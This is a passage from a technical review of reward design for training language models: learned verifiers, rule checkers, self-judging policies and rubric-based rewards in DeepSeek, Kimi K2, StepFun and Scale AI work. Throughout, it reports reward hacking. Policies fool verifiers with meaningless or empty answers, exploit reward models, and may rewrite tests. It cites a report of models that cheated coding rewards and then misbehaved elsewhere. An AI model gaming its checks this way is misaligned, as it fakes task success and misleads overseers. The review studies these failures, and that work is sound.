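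But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because xVerify came from a different team, was trained on different data, and has no version that reasons first. Reasoning also can't explain the large difference between generative verifiers. Qwen2.5-72B, a general model that reasons before it answers, accepted only 1.2% of the fakes, while a mathematical model of the same size and family accepted 12.0%.

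How often fake answers fool a verifier also doesn't predict whether a policy will hack it. The policy used two kinds of meaningless output against the fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. One of them fooled this verifier about half as often as it fooled the untrained model the verifier came from (10.6% against 20.8%). Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the untrained verifier's flaws, but the same starting policy found very similar flaws in the fine-tuned one.

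The prompt for untrained verifiers included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The prompt for fine-tuned verifiers left out that instruction but included the original question. If Huang and colleagues used the same prompts during reinforcement learning, the missing instruction may have caused some of the harm they attribute to fine-tuning. It can't explain all of the harm, because general-verifier wasn't hacked.

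A judge that gives only binary verdicts can still be exploited. Gupta and Joshi report another group's experiments in which policies trained against a binary judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on MATH, mostly by learning to submit empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seeds. A single clean run with xVerify is therefore fairly weak evidence that it resists exploitation, since a verifier whose runs collapse half the time could easily produce one too.

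The same group then fine-tuned the judge on the fakes it had accepted, which prevented all eight collapses they had seen on two datasets. A new search still found fakes that the improved judge accepted 9 to 31% of the time. This suggests that a verifier's training data matters a good deal, whether or not it reasons first. Huang and colleagues' advice to prefer discriminative verifiers is reasonable, but it would be safer to test any verifier on meaningless answers and to compare its rewards with an independent judge's throughout training.

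### When the reference answer is a paragraph

Rules do much worse when the reference answer is free text. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used two large collections of Chinese exam questions. One contains school mathematics, with reference answers that average 34 to 54 words because many include working or cover several sub-questions. The other contains university questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics, with the answer options removed so that the policy had to write its own answer. They found that only 60.3% of the maths questions and 45.4% of the multi-subject ones had a single numerical answer that rules could check.

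A large language model can do the comparison instead. A 7B policy reached 62.7% on the maths questions when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct provided the reward, but only 58.8% when an untrained 7B verifier did. Su and colleagues therefore trained a 7B verifier to imitate the large one. They first trained a policy on 40,000 questions, sampling four responses per question and using the 72B model's yes-or-no judgements as the reward. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting 160,000 responses and their judgements.

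The larger model, not a rule, produced these labels by deciding whether each response matched the reference answer. Experts wrote many of the reference answers, but the small verifier still learned the larger model's mistakes. The main benefit of distilling one judge into another is that the reward takes less compute to produce.

The choice of training responses may have helped, because they came from a policy that was changing during reinforcement learning and so include the formatting faults and odd answers that a verifier has to handle in practice. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, by contrast, had learned only from the responses of a fixed, much stronger model.

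The verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, then answers yes or no without reasoning. Its binary reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its soft reward is the probability it assigns to yes, so a borderline match might get 0.7, less than a clear match would.

Su and colleagues compared these rewards with two rules. The binary rule checks whether the reference answer appears in the response. The soft rule is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The table shows the accuracy of policies trained with each reward on 30,000 questions, using three similar reinforcement learning algorithms.

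| Reward | Maths: REINFORCE | Maths: REINFORCE++ | Maths: RLOO | Multi-subject: REINFORCE | Multi-subject: REINFORCE++ | Multi-subject: RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, binary | 57.2 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 24.2 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| Rule, soft | 41.7 | 46.2 | 44.6 | 20.3 | 21.4 | 16.6 |
| 72B model, binary | 62.7 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 26.6 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| 72B model, soft | 62.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
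| 7B verifier, binary | 62.5 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 27.3 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
| 7B verifier, soft | 62.2 | 61.3 | 62.9 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

Before training, the policy scored 43.4 on maths and 15.0 on the multi-subject questions.

The 7B verifier did about as well as the 72B model, and both did better than the rules in every column. On maths, soft and binary rewards from a model worked almost equally well, probably because the verifier gives most mathematical answers a probability close to 0 or 1. On the multi-subject questions, the soft reward raised scores by two to four points with REINFORCE and RLOO. With REINFORCE++, it made no difference for the 7B verifier and lowered the score for the 72B model. Su and colleagues emphasise the largest gain, from 27.3 to 31.2, but the advantage of soft rewards depends on the algorithm.

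The soft rule was the worst reward, and with REINFORCE it left the policy slightly worse at maths than before training. More detailed rewards help only if the detail relates to correctness, and the soft rule measures word overlap. Suppose the reference answer is "90 degrees". The correct response "So the angle must be 90 degrees" shares two of seven distinct words with it and scores 0.29, while the wrong answer "80 degrees" shares one of three and scores 0.33.

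More training data widened the gap between the rules and the verifier. As the number of questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000, policies trained with the 7B verifier improved from 63.4% to 65.0% on maths and from 30.8% to 35.0% on the multi-subject questions. With the binary rule, maths accuracy peaked at 63.1% and then fell to 51.7%, and multi-subject accuracy fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. This looks like overoptimisation of the rule. Su and colleagues don't explain the decline, but a rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer may be easy to exploit.

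Both rules, however, are much cruder than Math-Verify. The comparison shows that word matching checks long answers poorly, but it gives little evidence of how a carefully built checker would do on questions suited to it.

The test also favours the learned rewards to some extent, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both supplied the judgements used in training and graded the results. A policy that had learned to exploit Qwen's mistakes would have received credit for them. Qwen's grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's overall, so the advantage is probably at least partly real. But Su and colleagues don't report the agreement separately for policies trained against the verifiers, where any exploitation would show up.

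### Larger verifiers without special training

More recent projects often skip fine-tuning and prompt a strong general model to act as the verifier. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* for problems whose answers are equations, matrices or piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 gave different verdicts on an answer, and human reviewers judged o3 correct in 158 of them.

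Math-Verify scored 6%, but the sample leaves out every case in which the two agreed, so the score does not measure its general accuracy. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly rejected 70 answers and wrongly accepted 88. A rule checker's near-perfect precision on short numerical answers therefore may not hold for more complicated ones.

Qwen3-4B, a small general model, agreed with the human verdicts on 92% of the same 168 cases. The best fine-tuned verifier, which has 32 billion parameters, did about as well, while general-verifier agreed on 83%. Aggarwal and colleagues got their best training results with gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI that agreed with the human verdicts on 95%.

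StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar choice for a model with 196 billion parameters. StepFun uses rules to check logic puzzles, code and instruction following, and a prompted gpt-oss-120b to check science and mathematics answers. In a 450-step test on an internal model, training with this verifier gave results 2.0% better on average than training with Math-Verify.

That is close to the gain Huang and colleagues found with a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters. However, besides comparing answers, StepFun's verifier is prompted to read the solution and reject a correct final answer if the reasoning contains errors or contradictions, or if the response only copies the question. These instructions should make meaningless outputs less likely to pass, and they also change what the policy is rewarded for. StepFun didn't test a version that checked only the final answer, so the 2.0%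 could come from recognising more correct answers, rejecting those reached by faulty reasoning, or both.

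## Combining checkable and open-ended tasks: DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4

A general assistant has to handle both tasks that a program can check, such as competition problems, and open-ended tasks, such as writing birthday poems. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have published three ways of training one model on both kinds of task. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) uses programmatic rules to reward reasoning and separate reward models for most other tasks. Kimi K2 (July 2025) uses a critic to judge open-ended answers and keeps training that critic on tasks that programs can check. In DeepSeek-V4 (2026), the policy judges its own answers, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge.

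### DeepSeek-R1: programs for reasoning

DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with the model and expanded it in January 2026. It describes two models built on the same base, which has 671 billion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned only from programmatic rules. Its reward was

reward = accuracy + format,

with equal weights. The accuracy part checks the final answer against a reference or runs the code against tests. The format part checks that the model puts its reasoning between designated tags.

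DeepSeek chose its reasoning tasks to suit such checks. It used 26,000 maths questions but no proofs, because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. Its 22,000 science questions are all multiple-choice, with four to eight options, so a blind guess earns the full reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of compute and complicated the pipeline.

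DeepSeek reports no experiment that tests this choice on reasoning tasks, and a year earlier it had used a learned reward model for mathematics in DeepSeekMath. But the concern is reasonable for such a long run. The fine-tuned verifier that Huang and colleagues tested led to collapse within about 450 iterations, and R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps.

The rules did not reward readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added another programmatic rule that rewards reasoning in proportion to the share of its words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this rule kept the language consistent, left maths scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek kept the rule because people prefer reasoning they can read.

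### Reward models for helpfulness and safety

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable examples of reasoning, applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with reinforcement learning that combined rule-based rewards and reward models.

Some of the 800,000 examples are answers to questions that rules can't check. DeepSeek had its chat model DeepSeek-V3 compare those answers with a reference, and kept the ones DeepSeek-V3 judged correct. The judge's mistakes do less harm here than in reinforcement learning, because the policy learns once from the accepted answers and can't keep searching for wrong answers that the judge accepts.

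DeepSeek-V3 also produced the preference labels for the helpfulness reward model. It compared each pair of responses to the same prompt four times, with the order randomised because judges often favour a response for its position. Each time, it wrote its own answer first, then chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first response being "significantly better" to the second being "significantly better". DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept a pair only if the difference exceeded 1. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2, a pair with four "slightly better" verdicts for the same response is dropped, but a pair with three of those and one "significantly better" is kept.

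This left 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses similar across the dataset, so that the reward model couldn't predict the labels from length. The filter removes noisy labels but also close calls, so the reward model sees few pairs of good answers that differ only slightly.

The safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It is pointwise, meaning it scores each response on its own, and it evaluates the whole response, including the reasoning. The helpfulness model evaluates only the final summary that the user sees, which keeps it from interfering with the policy's reasoning.

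Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and only that dataset's reward model scores the response. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards add helpfulness and safety scores together, but R1 gets no reward for being helpful on safety prompts. A refusal that the safety model rates as safe therefore scores well even if a useful answer would have been just as safe. Whether this made R1 refuse too often depends on how many harmless prompts the safety dataset contained, which DeepSeek doesn't report.

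### What the last stage gained

The final stage had 1,700 steps and used the learned rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek had found that training with them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. The table shows the scores after each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | ArenaHard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rules only, from the base model | 77.9% | 1,444 | 53.6% | 24.7% |
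| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on readable reasoning | 59.0% | 1,534 | 77.0% | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning with rules | 74.0% | 1,687 | 73.2% | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 75.6% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | Rules, then rules and reward models | 79.8% | 2,029 | 92.3% | 87.6% |

Reinforcement learning with rules alone hardly helped on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval, the two benchmarks scored by a judge model. In stage 2, one score rose by about six points and the other fell by about four. The final stage added reward models and general prompts, and the scores rose by 17 and 25 points, so these two additions together probably account for most of the gain.

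The size of the gain is less certain. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the reward model learned to predict roughly the kind of verdict that the benchmark measures. A different model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the benchmark, but similar instructions may lead both models to favour similar answers. A week after its release, R1 also shared first place in Chatbot Arena's style-corrected ranking, which is based on users' votes between anonymous models. This shows that people liked the finished model, but it doesn't show which training stage was responsible.

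DeepSeek documents one case of reward hacking. In a run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. DeepSeek attributes this to biases in the reward model. The evidence is a little indirect, because programming contests don't measure helpfulness. The two curves would have looked the same if the answers had really become more helpful while the policy got worse at programming. Human ratings of the answers could have shown which of the two happened.

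Stopping early mattered because the KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. Its coefficient β was only 0.001, and in the first round of reinforcement learning, whose settings the final stage mostly kept, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Suppose that the policy reaches the optimum for its reward before each replacement. After k rounds, its probabilities are proportional to

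π₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β),

which is the optimum for a penalty of β/k measured from the original model. Moving the reference therefore makes the penalty weaker the longer training lasts. That is useful when the reward is reliable and a long run keeps improving the policy, but it offers little protection from a reward model with errors.

### Policies exploit programs too

DeepSeek treats programmatic rules as safe enough for thousands of training steps and learned rewards as safe for a few hundred. Anthropic's experience suggests that the difference in safety is less clear. In November 2025, it reported that models had learned to cheat programmatic rewards in coding tasks like those it uses to train its production models, and that they then misbehaved in situations unrelated to those tasks.

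In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues suggest that such behaviour spreads because a policy that repeatedly earns reward through shortcuts may learn a general strategy of satisfying whatever evaluates it rather than doing the task. They also point out that a check on the final answer rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a sound derivation. A policy that can use tools may even be able to rewrite the tests.

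How easily a policy can exploit a checking program depends on the task. A maths checker compares one answer with a key that the policy can't see, which leaves little to exploit apart from the checker's parsing. DeepSeek also kept the test cases for its contest problems hidden. A coding agent that can edit files in the environment where the tests run has far more to exploit. R1 therefore provides evidence for using rules on short answers and isolated programs, but little evidence about whether rules are safe for agents.

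### Training a judge with a rule: DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek's reward models give a score without any reasoning. A judge that reasons first may be harder to mislead on complicated answers, but it has to learn to judge well. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge, the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM, with the same kind of reinforcement learning that trained R1-Zero.

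The judge reads a prompt and one or more responses. It writes principles for this particular prompt, criticises each response in the light of them, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. A program then extracts the scores and compares them with a known preference:

reward = +1 if the response known to be best has the highest score, and −1 otherwise.

Suppose a dataset marks the second of three responses as the best. The judge earns +1 for scores of 6, 8 and 7, but −1 for 8, 8 and 5, because a tie for first place doesn't count. If there is only one response, the judge has to predict its label exactly to earn +1. GRPO then makes the principles and critiques that led to correct verdicts more likely.

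The rule does not check the principles or critiques. With two responses, a judge that assigns different scores at random is right half the time, and whatever it wrote before a correct guess gets the same reward as careful reasoning. Over many samples this should mostly average out, since sound reasoning is right more often. However, an unsound habit that happens to predict the labels will persist. If the preferred answers in the dataset tend to be flattering, the rule rewards a judge for favouring flattery and for making up a plausible-sounding principle to justify it.

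"Checkable" therefore means less here than it does in mathematics, because nobody checks that the label is right.

Liu and colleagues first taught the judge the format by fine-tuning it on its own correct judgements. For difficult examples, they put the correct verdict in the prompt and asked for a critique that led to it. Given the verdict, the judge sometimes wrote a perfunctory critique, especially on reasoning tasks. They give this as one reason for adding reinforcement learning afterwards, in which the judge doesn't see the verdict. They used no reward for format and instead relied on a larger KL penalty to preserve the format and avoid severe biases.

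An early experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the choice of principles matters. They tested Gemma-2-27B, the model on which they built the judge, on the difficult chat comparisons in the benchmark RewardBench. It scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o and filtered to keep only those that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. GPT-4o scored 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8% under the same three conditions. The filtered principles had an advantage, though, because the filter used the correct answers to the same comparisons. A principle such as "the answer should be brief" passes the filter when the shorter response happens to be better, so it can reveal the answer without being good advice.

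Because the judge writes different principles each time, its scores can also be combined by voting. Liu and colleagues sample up to 32 judgements, shuffling the responses each time, and add up the scores. A single score can take only ten values, but the sum of 32 can take 289, which allows finer distinctions. They also trained a small scalar model to recognise sound judgements and used it to guide the vote. Sampling the 27-billion-parameter judge enough times worked better than training a larger model, of up to 671 billion parameters. The drawback is that every reward now requires several pages of generated text.

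Reasoning doesn't make a judge better at every task. Among the baselines that Liu and colleagues reproduced, a scalar Bradley-Terry model scored 66.7% at picking out correct answers, while a conventional judge scored 58.8%. On RMB, a broader benchmark for reward models, the judge scored higher, with 64.8% to the scalar model's 57.9%. Their averages over four benchmarks differed by less than a point.

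### Kimi K2: a critic that learns from checkable tasks

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), programs check its answers in maths and logic and run tests on its code. Code also checks countable constraints in instructions, such as a length limit, while a judge model handles constraints that need interpretation. Another check looks for responses that falsely claim to have followed the instruction, which is an easy way for a policy to fool a judge.

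For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, K2 produces several responses, then acts as a critic and ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics describe general values, such as clarity. Others forbid a response from opening with praise for the user or the question, or from explaining why it is a good response. Such an explanation is of little use to the reader but may well sway the critic. Moonshot AI says these prohibitions are meant to eliminate reward hacking, and they appear to list tricks that earlier policies had used.

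The critic first learned to judge from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot AI keeps updating it with K2's latest responses to checkable tasks. The published description doesn't give the critic's loss, but the obvious method would be to show it one response that passed the check and one that failed, and reward it for preferring the one that passed. A program could then keep producing new preference labels at almost no cost. Moonshot AI claims that this training also improves the critic's judgement of tasks that have no check.

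Correcting K2's critic on checkable tasks could improve its skill on open-ended ones, since noticing a contradiction in a proof may use some of the same abilities as noticing one in a short story. It could also improve the critic's familiarity with the current policy, as fresh labels did for the reward models in the Atari experiments. K2's critic also sees the policy's latest outputs, but the program corrects its verdicts only on the checkable ones. If the policy learns that sentimental endings win story comparisons, unit tests will not correct the critic's preference for them.

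### Does the skill transfer?

Moonshot AI's section on reinforcement learning doesn't isolate the effect of updating the critic. A direct test would train K2 twice, once with updates to the critic and once with the critic frozen after its initial training. People would then rate both critics' verdicts on creative writing, and the writing of the two resulting policies. Moonshot AI doesn't describe such a comparison. It states that the approach improves performance but doesn't measure by how much.

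Kimi K2 is good at open-ended tasks. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, it won 85.0% of comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 72.8% and Claude Opus 4 at 68.5%. In July 2025, users' votes on LMArena ranked it first among open models and fifth overall. But pretraining, fine-tuning, the rubrics and the preference data could all have contributed to these results, and K2 might have done as well with a frozen critic.

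Evidence from other systems gives only modest support to the claim. If recognising correct answers helped a model recognise good answers in general, the same reward models should do well at both. Liu and colleagues list scores for twelve reward models and judges on correctness, human preferences and RMB. Correctness scores have a correlation of 0.34 with human-preference scores and −0.43 with RMB scores, but with so few models neither differs reliably from zero. These results suggest that the two abilities are fairly separate, but the models vary in many other ways, so the results don't rule out that training a given model on correctness would help it recognise good answers in general.

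R1's second stage gives similar evidence about writing answers, as opposed to judging them. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards raised the model's AIME score by 15 points and lowered its ArenaHard score by 4. Transfer probably works best for open-ended tasks with something like a checkable part, such as advice that depends on a calculation, and worst for questions of tone.

Moonshot AI acknowledges that the rubrics may also bias K2 towards confident answers, even when the subject is uncertain, because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation. Fein and colleagues found the same preference in scalar reward models, which had learned it from data, whereas people wrote it into K2's rubrics, probably to discourage empty disclaimers. Training on maths problems seems unlikely to correct the bias, since a correct final answer needs no hedging.

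To limit some other side effects, Moonshot AI set a maximum response length for each type of task and penalized responses that exceeded it. It also kept training K2 on hand-selected examples during reinforcement learning so that the model wouldn't forget abilities the rewards didn't cover.

### DeepSeek-V4: the policy as its own judge

By 2026 DeepSeek had abandoned the scalar reward models it used for R1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the policy itself to evaluate its answers to hard-to-verify tasks, guided by rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the model's ability to write answers and to evaluate them together. Simple rules and test cases are still used for the other tasks.

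DeepSeek doesn't say which reward it uses to train the model's judging. The most likely candidate is the rule from DeepSeek-GRM, with human annotations supplying the known preferences. DeepSeek claims that the model's own reasoning makes the scores highly robust and that a small, varied set of annotations is enough for better performance. It gives no figures for either claim and no comparison with a separate judge, so these claims are weaker evidence than R1's documented failure.

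V4 also changes how the two kinds of reward meet. R1 learned from both in its final stage, which is how a helpfulness reward could damage its programming. For V4, DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each domain, including mathematics, coding and instruction following, and then combines more than ten of them in one model. That model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. It minimises

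w₁ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ · KL(π ‖ π₂) + …,

where π is the combined model, each πᵢ is a specialist and each wᵢ is a weight.

Training the specialists separately should limit some of the damage from a flawed reward. A writing specialist can exploit its judge without making the mathematics specialist any worse, and DeepSeek can stop or repeat one specialist's training without affecting the others. But the final step, which combines the specialists, uses no reward, so nothing in it would remove bad behavior. If the writing specialist has learned to produce flattery because its judge rewards it, the combined model learns to do so too.

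### A separate judge at StepFun

StepFun kept the judge for Step 3.5 Flash separate from the policy. The judge, a reasoning model, compares each response with a fixed reference response and outputs a confidence, c, that the new response is better. The policy's reward is the Bradley-Terry win rate, σ(c). A penalty for excessive length lowers c before σ is applied. If c falls from 1.0 to 0.5, for example, the reward drops from 0.73 to 0.62.

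Comparing each response with one reference takes far fewer judgements than comparing every pair, as a ranking like K2's might require. The win rate also can't exceed 1. When c is 3, the reward is 0.95, so an exploit that raises c to 5 gains only 0.04 more. But a policy well ahead of its reference also learns little from further real improvement.

StepFun gives no reward to a response that contains invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language. The rule against overconfidence is nearly the opposite of K2's rubrics, which discourage expressions of doubt.

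StepFun trained the judge on preference pairs, with a loss much like the one for scalar reward models. Under DeepSeek-GRM's rule, a judge earns full reward even when it reaches the correct verdict by luck. StepFun addressed this weakness with another model, MetaRM, which reads the judge's reasoning and lowers the judge's reward when a correct verdict rests on flawed logic. In a 200-step test on an internal model, adding MetaRM improved results by 0.5 to 3% on every benchmark. This is one of the few measurements in these pipelines that isolates a single part of the judge's training.

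| System | Reward for open-ended tasks | How the judge relates to the policy | What trains the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Scalar scores for helpfulness or safety | Separate networks | DeepSeek-V3's preferences and safety labels |
| Kimi K2 | Ranking against rubrics | The same model acts as critic | Preference data, then results on checkable tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Judgement guided by rubrics | The same network | Reinforcement learning and a few human annotations |
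| Step 3.5 Flash | Win rate against a fixed reference | A separate network with the same starting model | Preference pairs, with a penalty for flawed reasoning |

### Shared reasoning and shared blind spots

A policy that judges its own responses can use everything it knows to do so. A small reward model may be unable to follow a long legal argument that a much larger policy has written, but the policy can, and its judging improves as its reasoning does. The developer also has one fewer network to store and retrain. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on the same starting model as the policy trained it more reliably than others did, which offers some support for using a judge related to the policy.

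The danger is that a judge with the same knowledge as the policy also has the same misconceptions. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and evaluator that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

An invented example shows what this depends on. Suppose that a model answers a history question with a popular myth 70% of the time and correctly 30% of the time. As a judge, it also prefers the myth in 70% of comparisons, and the reward for each answer is its win rate. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the myth odds of

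(0.7/0.3) · exp((0.7 − 0.3)/0.1) = 127 to 1,

so it now repeats the myth more than 99% of the time. If the judge instead picks the correct answer in 60% of comparisons, the same calculation reduces the myth to 24%.

In this example, self-judging helps whenever the model picks the correct answer as the better one more than half the time, however rarely it writes that answer. Reasoning before the verdict can raise the rate above half, because a model that writes a myth when answering directly may still reject it after comparing two answers carefully. On questions where reasoning doesn't help, optimisation makes the model nearly certain to give the answer it already favours. Voting doesn't help with those questions either, because a judge that prefers the myth 70% of the time will choose it about 99% of the time when the verdict is the majority of 32 votes.

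Using a separate network only partly solves the problem. StepFun's judge and policy both come from the same fine-tuned model, and R1's helpfulness model was trained on judgments from DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1. Even the separately pretrained reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested made some of the same mistakes.

Information from outside the model, such as a test result, a source document or a human label, can correct a shared error. All four pipelines have plenty of it for mathematics and code. For open-ended tasks, K2's critic gets its continuing corrections from other kinds of task, and V4's judge relies on a deliberately small set of annotations. Those annotations will help most if DeepSeek collects them where the model is confident and people disagree with it, because neither more reasoning nor more votes will fix those cases.

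## Rubrics written for each prompt and the models that grade them

Kimi K2's critic and DeepSeek-V4's judge both use rubrics, but neither developer has fully explained how it turns a list of criteria into a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method. For each training prompt, one language model writes a list of criteria and another decides which of them a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

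OpenAI's safety propositions were general enough to apply to thousands of prompts, but a rubric can include a criterion as specific as whether the response gives the right dose for one patient. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object, except that a constitution is fixed before anyone sees the prompt and a rubric is adapted to the prompt.

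### From a checklist to a score

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, in both cases with the reference answer in view. A rubric has about 7.5 criteria on average. Each criterion has to make sense on its own and carries one of four labels: Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a likely mistake). The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward is

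r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k),

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't.

When a rubric has a single criterion of weight 1, the reward is c₁. If c₁ is an exact match with a known answer, which code can grade, this is ordinary RLVR. Longer rubrics use the same formula, but a model supplies the values of c, so its errors enter the reward.

One of the published medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. The rubric below is shortened and adapted from the original. Its last criterion describes a fault and has a negative weight.

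| Criterion | Weight | True of the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | No |
| Explains that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes |
| Gives no warning about correcting too fast | −0.9 | Yes |

With negative weights, the usual practice is to divide by the positive weights only, so that a perfect response scores 1. This response scores

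(1.0 + 0.3 − 0.9) / (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.20.

If it had included the warning, it would have scored 0.65.

In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues avoided negative weights by phrasing each pitfall as something to do, such as "warns about correcting too fast", worth +0.9. The two scores are then 0.45 and 0.76. This makes no difference to GRPO, because for any one prompt the two methods' scores differ only by a shift and a change of scale, which GRPO's standardisation removes. The choice of method would matter only if a developer also raised negative scores to zero, which would give the worst responses the same score.

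The phrasing matters because the pitfall in the published rubric for this prompt still describes the fault, so a judge that applied it literally would reward a response for leaving out the warning.

### Results in medicine and science

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on 16 responses per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Gunjal and colleagues also tried an "implicit" version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, ahead of the formula. In relative terms, it improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with a judge that gave a rating without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

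A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. The rubric rows use the implicit version.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain judge | 23.9% |
| Judge with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on the reference answer | 35.9% |

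Giving the plain judge either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and giving it a rubric written using the reference answer raised the score by 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beats the judge with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

The details of the rubric mattered less. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls made no difference because a policy's typical mistakes are hard for a model to predict. Inconsistent phrasing may be another reason.

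In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini used rubrics to grade both the training responses and the HealthBench answers. A policy that had learned what GPT-4o-mini rewards when it applies a rubric would therefore have scored well on HealthBench too. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the gain there, though smaller, is better evidence that the policy improved.

### Distilling a large grader into a small one

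A rubric is an explicit rule, but the model that applies it can be trained like any other reward model. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) distilled the grading ability of Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B. The large model judged chosen and rejected responses from a preference dataset, criterion by criterion. The researchers kept only the judgements that agreed with the dataset's preference labels and fine-tuned the small model on them. The small model's accuracy rose from 86.3% to 93.2%.

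The filter is weaker than it sounds, because a judgement with two errors that cancel out would still agree with the preference label.

During reinforcement learning, the small grader produces the score

S = (2 × hard rules met + principles met) / (2 × number of hard rules + number of principles),

where hard rules are explicit requirements, such as a format, and principles are general qualities, such as completeness.

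The policy in this system also writes its own rubric before it answers, and half of its reward depends on how well the answer meets that rubric. It could earn reward by writing easy criteria. To discourage this, another part of the reward is highest for ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. Without that part, the policy wrote an average of 4.5 criteria instead of 8.3 on EvalAgent, an open-ended benchmark, and its score fell from 50.1% to 45.6%.

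The full method averaged 57.9 across three instruction-following benchmarks, 3.87 points above training with the dataset's rubrics alone. That gain comes from having the policy write a rubric first. It is little evidence about the distilled grader, which supplied rewards for both policies. The paper doesn't include a policy trained with the original 8B grader, which would have shown whether the distillation helped.

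### Sending checkable criteria to code

A rubric can mix criteria that code can check with others that need judgement. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) handles the two kinds separately in tasks that combine images and text. If a criterion concerns something like a time, a number or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the response and code compares it with the target. For the remaining criteria, the same language model judges the response and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1.

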